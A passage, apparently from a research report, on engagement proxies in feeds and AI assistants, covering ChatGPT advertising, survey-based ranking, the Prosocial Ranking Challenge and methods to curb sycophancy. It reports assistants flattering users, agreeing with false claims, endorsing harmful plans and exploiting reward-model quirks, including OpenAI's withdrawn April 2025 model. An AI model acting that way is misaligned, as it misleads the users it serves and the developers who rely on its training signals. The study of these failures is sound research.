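The system returns items that already exist, so it has the same options as a ranker. Its objective, predicting the next interaction, is a form of engagement prediction, so the method changes how the system finds items but not the proxy. Carroll and colleagues write that such models are expensive to run and difficult to scale to very large catalogues.

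### Advertising in assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By 21 October, it was offering them in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. About 60,000 were active in early October, according to an analyst's estimate in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August.

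OpenAI set out its objectives before the test in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It said that it optimises answers for helpfulness and that ads do not influence them. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

ChatGPT's advertising system is a ranker attached to a generator. It chooses ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", according to OpenAI's help page. It matches them to the current conversation and, for users who allow it, to past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction between advertisers. Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and clicks are as weak a proxy here as they are in a feed.

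If OpenAI keeps its advertising system separate from its assistant, a flaw in the advertising proxy will produce bad ads without making the assistant's answers worse. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust an assistant trained to generate advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't train its assistant to do this, but outsiders can't inspect the reward to check.

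Advertising could also affect answers indirectly, by influencing which finished version of an assistant a company chooses. If two versions are equally helpful but people send 10 per cent more messages to one of them, the company gets about 10 per cent more opportunities to show ads with that version, and it will look better in the accounts. OpenAI's promise about time spent is meant to rule out choosing a version for that reason. According to an opinion column on Advisor Perspectives (2026), this promise would be harder to keep than two of the company's others.

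In a March update in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people seldom dismissed ads. It gave no figures, and people may leave an ad alone because they haven't noticed it. According to AdExchanger, the ads have since become less conspicuous. They used to appear in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label, but the latest design has no box and puts the label off to one side. A spokesperson told AdExchanger that people "shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad".

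During the original test, OpenAI excluded ads near health topics, so the woman with the blood-pressure tablets should not have seen an ad under her conversation. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether that conversation could affect the ads shown under a later conversation about recipes.

Newer formats bring ads closer to the generated content. OpenAI introduced larger visual ads that appear while ChatGPT is creating an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). It also began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September (CNA, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*). In October it said it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries*, 2026). If a sponsored agent writes its own replies and its developer trains it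 on purchases, it could find persuasive wording that no copywriter had thought of.

### Social media again, or considered wishes?

Critics who expect assistants to repeat the history of social media have a good argument about incentives. Anderson and colleagues note that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued use, even when people would be better off using the product less. Developers have also trained assistants on users' reactions. Advertising now gives OpenAI a reason to seek more conversations on its free plan.

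Generating content costs more than ranking it, so extra use isn't always profitable. iAfrica reports that Sora earned an estimated $2.1 million from in-app purchases over its lifetime, which can't have paid for much video generation. A subscriber who pays a fixed fee and talks all day may also cost the company more than the fee. Advertising weakens this incentive to limit use, because each additional conversation can bring in revenue.

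Social media's legal history may also discourage developers from copying it too closely. In August 2026, Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general to resolve litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion (Meta, 2026). The settlement shows other companies how much such claims can cost, though it doesn't establish that the feeds caused the harm.

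In a post promoting ChatGPT's advertising business, OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a different kind of product, one that people come to "with clear goals", such as choosing software or looking for a job. This description fits some uses much better than others. Someone who asks for help with a budget has told the system what they want, while a feed has to infer it from behaviour. But people who open a companion app for company may have no particular task in mind.

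A person who starts a conversation with a clear goal may also regret continuing it for three hours. In the model of impulsive and reflective selves, the reflective self opens the app, and the wasted time comes later. A request also doesn't show what kind of answer the person would endorse on reflection. The woman with the tablets wants to stay healthy, but she would also like to hear that she can stop taking them. If she gives a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with her, the developer can't tell which wish it satisfied.

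## Which changes of objective have been tested, and did they work?

In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but over a longer period more people kept coming back. YouTube later began surveying some viewers about videos, training a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and using those predictions in the ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects this history and many other findings from platforms' own tests. It draws on leaked documents, published research and a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms, so part of its evidence is testimony from people who work on these systems.

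### Asking users

Five of the seven platforms were already predicting survey answers. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. Even a correlation this weak can help a ranker, because it chooses from many items. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the item with the highest prediction out of 100 will, on average, get answers about half a standard deviation above the mean. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive", so the workshop may have attracted platforms with an unusual interest in them.

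Survey results also depend on wording. Participants had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5, so YouTube used a scale on which four of the five options were favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can test questions until it finds one whose answers support a decision it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

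In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In another test, it used predictions of which posts people would dismiss by tapping the small X in the corner. This reduced the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

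### Weighing a good signal against a predictable one

Survey answers and deliberate reactions are scarcer than clicks, so they are harder to predict. The rule that Milli and colleagues derived therefore divides how faithfully a signal reflects value by the variance of the signal's prediction.

Suppose a good video's predicted like score is on average 1 point higher than a poor one's, and its predicted click score is 0.5 points higher. The noise in the predictions has a variance of 4 for likes and 0.25 for clicks. The table shows how often each choice of weights ranks the good video first.

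| Weights | Good video ranked first |
|---|---|
| Likes only | 64% |
| In proportion to faithfulness (2 for likes, 1 for clicks) | 67% |
| Clicks only | 76% |
| Faithfulness divided by variance (1 for likes, 8 for clicks) | 79% |

Here, giving more weight to likes, the better signal, makes the feed worse than using clicks alone. Adding likes with a small weight still improves the feed.

Milli and colleagues tried the rule on the 2017 links in a Facebook dataset of about 70 million web links. For each month, they estimated weights for six reactions and used them to rank the next month's popular links. Their weights produced more user value than either weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources.

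However, the researchers had to assume what users valued. They treated a "love" reaction as worth one unit and valued other reactions by their correlation with it, so the improvement in value partly reflects how they defined value. The improvement in source quality is better evidence, because the researchers had not used source quality to set the weights. Nobody saw the re-ranked links, so the test can't show how users or publishers would have responded.

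The theory covers publishers who try to manipulate the signals. At equilibrium, two competitors facing the same costs put in equal effort and their efforts cancel out, so the best weights for users stay the same. Publishers would still prefer signals that are hard to manipulate, because they would waste less effort. But the model assumes that manipulation doesn't change the item. In Immorlica and colleagues' model of clickbait, gimmicks make posts worse, so a platform that cares about its users has a reason to avoid signals that are easy to game.

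### Five alternative feeds on three platforms

The largest independent test of new ranking objectives ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned participants to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers:

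- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that contradict common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected people in both parties to value.
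- *Add News* inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which combined all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If polarisation follows a bell curve, the average person with an altered feed was less polarised than about 51 per cent of people with normal feeds. On a 100-point thermometer, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points. The average gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

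Stray and colleagues compare this estimate with the 2.1-degree change that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. The two are not quite equivalent, because the X study's figure measured only warmth towards the other party. The new estimate is also statistically fragile. It passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, but the researchers tested ten main outcomes. Without a correction for the number of tests, at least one outcome would pass by chance about 40 per cent of the time if no feed had any effect and the outcomes were independent. The estimates for all five feeds were in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had significant effects on their own.

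Daily time, measured only on desktop, fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. The researchers don't know why X differed, but the result is evidence that a feed can become slightly less divisive without users spending less time on it. X's normal ranking was apparently not maximizing the time these users spent there.

Participants with altered feeds trusted other people slightly more, but their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post on the results, suggests that news about political opponents may be unpleasant to read. The team also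 admits that it never really tested the feeds on users before the experiment. The feeds that replaced posts may have removed some that people valued.

The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and creators had no reason to adapt. Creators might write more constructively if that brought them a larger audience. They might also learn which phrases the classifier labels as compassion and add them to otherwise unchanged attacks. Some team members are now building ranking tools for Bluesky, where people will be able to choose such feeds.

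### Tests that last long enough

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. Some also keep a *holdout group*, a set of users who don't receive the change, and compare them with everyone else over months or years. Cunningham and colleagues describe three cases that show how much the measured effect can depend on the length of the test.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
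|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | Clicks fall | Retention rises |
| YouTube lowers the scores of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook removes several quality measures from some users' ranking | Impressions are up about 0.4% after one month | Activity is lower after two years |

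A team that judged YouTube's tabloid test after three weeks would probably have dropped the change. These cases suggest that improving quality can reduce use of a platform slightly at first and make up the loss later. They may not be typical, since companies have more reason to publicise changes that succeeded. Dropping engagement ranking altogether reduces use far more. In Guess and colleagues' 2020 experiment, a chronological feed reduced time spent by about 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

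The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes requiring platforms to run long tests. Each year, a platform would freeze the design for a new holdout group for at least 12 months, then publish how that group compared with other users on retention, satisfaction and measures of harm. Changes made only to prevent immediate harm, such as reducing suicidal thoughts, could still apply to the holdout group. An independent auditor would check that the platform had not neglected the old system, because neglect would make the new one look better than it was.

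The proposal would also require platforms to disclose their ranking weights, the data they use and the metrics they judge their product teams by. Platforms would have to offer users at least one feed designed for their long-term value, and give minors such a feed by default. A platform that didn't know what served minors in the long run would have to give them a non-personalised feed.

Changing a default affects more people than offering a choice. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. A harder problem is that each platform would decide for itself what long-term value means. Retention is an especially doubtful measure of it, because people also return out of habit. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 had done well on daily return visits. The Knight-Georgetown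 Institute therefore asks for surveys and measures of harm as well, though few ranking changes have a detectable effect on these. According to Cunningham and colleagues, effects on well-being or polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A simple comparison would need about 17,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations.

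A holdout group also can't show how a change affects creators, because its members see posts from creators who have already adapted to the new ranking. Comparing whole countries or communities could reveal more, but they differ in many ways besides the ranking.

These sources are not fully independent of one another. Jonathan Stray led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, co-wrote the workshop paper and belonged to the group that wrote *Better Feeds*.

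### A penalty for agreeing

For assistants, the most direct remedy for sycophancy is to subtract points from replies that agree with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues work out how many points it takes to stop training from making such agreement more common:

λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · log( m₁ / m₀ ) }

Here λ is the penalty, β is the optimisation pressure and r is the reward. The term m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. If every agreeing reply has a reward of 1 and every correcting reply has a reward of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for any β, which cancels the difference in reward.

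The penalty is harder to set when rewards vary, as in the earlier example where one agreeing reply in ten was charming enough to score 3 and the other nine scored 0. No penalty is needed at β = 0.2, but at β = 2 it has to be 1.36 to keep agreement at its original 30 per cent. If the developer then doubles the pressure to β = 4 without changing the penalty, agreement rises to about 80 per cent. A penalty that worked in one training run may therefore fail in a longer one.

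Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction is the smallest that keeps the trained policy from agreeing with false claims more often than the base policy does, as measured by KL divergence from the policy the developer would otherwise have trained. But the correction only prevents an increase, so if the base policy already agrees too often, the corrected policy will too.

The developer also needs a program that detects when the user is wrong and when a reply agrees with them. Agreement can be subtle, as when a reply mentions only the evidence on the user's side. Training against the program would make the replies it misses more common. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-N sampling less sycophantic. No one has tested whether the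 minimal penalty preserves more of an assistant's other qualities than a cruder one.

With a constraint, the developer first decides how much agreement is acceptable and then calculates the penalty weight that achieves it. The penalty still ends up as a term in a weighted sum, but in an ordinary weighted sum, as in Meta's training on hearts, the developer picks a weight for each reward and finds out afterwards how much of one it has traded for another.

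### Several judges, or different ones

Another remedy is to train several reward models and use the average or the lowest of their scores. A reply that exploits a quirk of one model will probably not score highly with the others. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, where the goal and the noise had equal variance, a reply that scored 4 had an expected goal value of 2. If that score were the average of four models with independent noise, the expected goal value would be 3.2. If half of the noise variance were common to all four, it would be about 2.5.

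Sycophancy is likely to be a shared error. If raters reward agreement, every model trained on their choices can learn to do the same, and averaging the models will preserve the bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when judging replies to their own questions, so having other people do the judging might reduce the bias. They also see their results as support for replacing human preferences with explicit rules or supervision by another model. But rules can contain the same bias, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with their criteria for social harmony.

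### Giving other people a veto

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, suggest that assistants flatter people partly because training considers only the user, and not the others whom the advice affects. Their method, published in October 2026, gives those people a simulated veto:

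1. A frozen copy of the model lists the people besides the user whom the advice could affect, and keeps the three most relevant. For someone who wants an AI to write their reviews of conference papers, these might include the papers' authors.
2. The model in training writes ten replies. It writes some of them from the other people's point of view, so that they don't all take the user's side.
3. The frozen copy labels each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then plays each of the three people and the user, and decides whether each could accept that stance.
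4. Training makes replies that everyone accepts more likely than replies that anyone vetoes.

The researchers use vetoes because an average would let a majority outvote the one person the advice would hurt. They trained four small open models on four kinds of prompt and tested them on new prompts of the same kinds. The ideal score in every row is zero.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: difference from how often people endorse the asker | 17.8 | 8.0 |
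| Plans to cause harm: replies that endorse the plan | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Disputes where Reddit users blamed the poster: model clears the poster | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One dispute told by each side in turn: model clears both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The endorsement figures count only replies that take an explicit side, so a model could improve its score by taking sides less often. Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers studied most closely, took sides more often after training, on 86 per cent of the harmful plans compared with 16 per cent before. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy to stay neutral. It almost never endorsed a plan explicitly, but it often comforted users and accepted their account of the situation. When a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, it told him his feelings were valid.

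The new training also introduced errors. Qwen3-8B's verdicts on the Reddit disputes became more accurate overall, but it more often blamed people whom the community had cleared. When given both sides of a dispute, it blamed both about as often as it cleared both. Some models also began to reply as if they were an injured party, describing their own hurt feelings. The researchers needed another round of training to correct this.

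The same preference data also made a 32-billion-parameter model less sycophantic. But another language model scored all the replies, and the researchers used Reddit users' verdicts as the standard for the disputes. The researchers did not ask the assistant's users whether the new advice was better or whether they would come back. A warning label would be cheaper than retraining, but according to research that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, labels change how people see a sycophantic assistant without reliably reducing its influence.

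### OpenAI's changes and tests of assistants

OpenAI responded to the April 2025 failure mainly by changing how it approves models. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user comparisons look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

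Under the new rule, the testers who felt the April model was slightly off could have blocked its release. But the company did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. A better check at the end of training does not change the reward, and a company that repeatedly trains models until one passes is also optimising against the check.

Rates of inappropriate agreement differed widely among the 14 assistants that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, so low rates are achievable, but the comparison doesn't show which training methods produce them. Their test also couldn't penalise a model for contradicting everyone. The test using Reddit disputes is better in this respect because it measures unfair criticism as well as unfair support.

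### When another proxy is an improvement

Every remedy here replaces one proxy with another or adds one. Survey answers stand in for satisfaction, a classifier's score for compassion, and a simulated veto for a real person's objection. Critics can fairly say that each of these will also fail if a developer optimises it hard enough.

However, a proxy only has to remain useful under the amount of optimization a developer applies. Watch time has serious faults, but it was better than clicks, because a misleading thumbnail can attract a click without keeping the viewer watching. Adding a signal also helps when its errors differ from those of the signals already in use. Predicted survey answers may help less than they appear to, since platforms often predict them partly from engagement.

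To show that a new proxy is better, developers have to optimise a system on it and then measure the result with something they did not train on. Accuracy on ordinary examples is not enough, because Raychev and colleagues found that a model that judged stories more accurately could be worse for training another model to write them. By that standard, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge has relatively strong evidence, because it ranked posts with classifiers and measured people's attitudes by survey. The evidence from YouTube is weaker, since retention benefits the company whether or not it benefits viewers.

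Measured commercial losses from modest changes to feeds have been small. YouTube lost 0.5 per cent of watch time at first in its tabloid test, Facebook lost 22 seconds a day in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and some changes eventually made up for their early losses. The commercial effect is much less clear for assistants. Meta did not report what its extra hearts meant for use or revenue. More than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison preferred the sycophantic assistant, but they chose after one short conversation with each. A company would need a holdout test lasting months to find out how many people with that preference would leave if it offered only a franker assistant.
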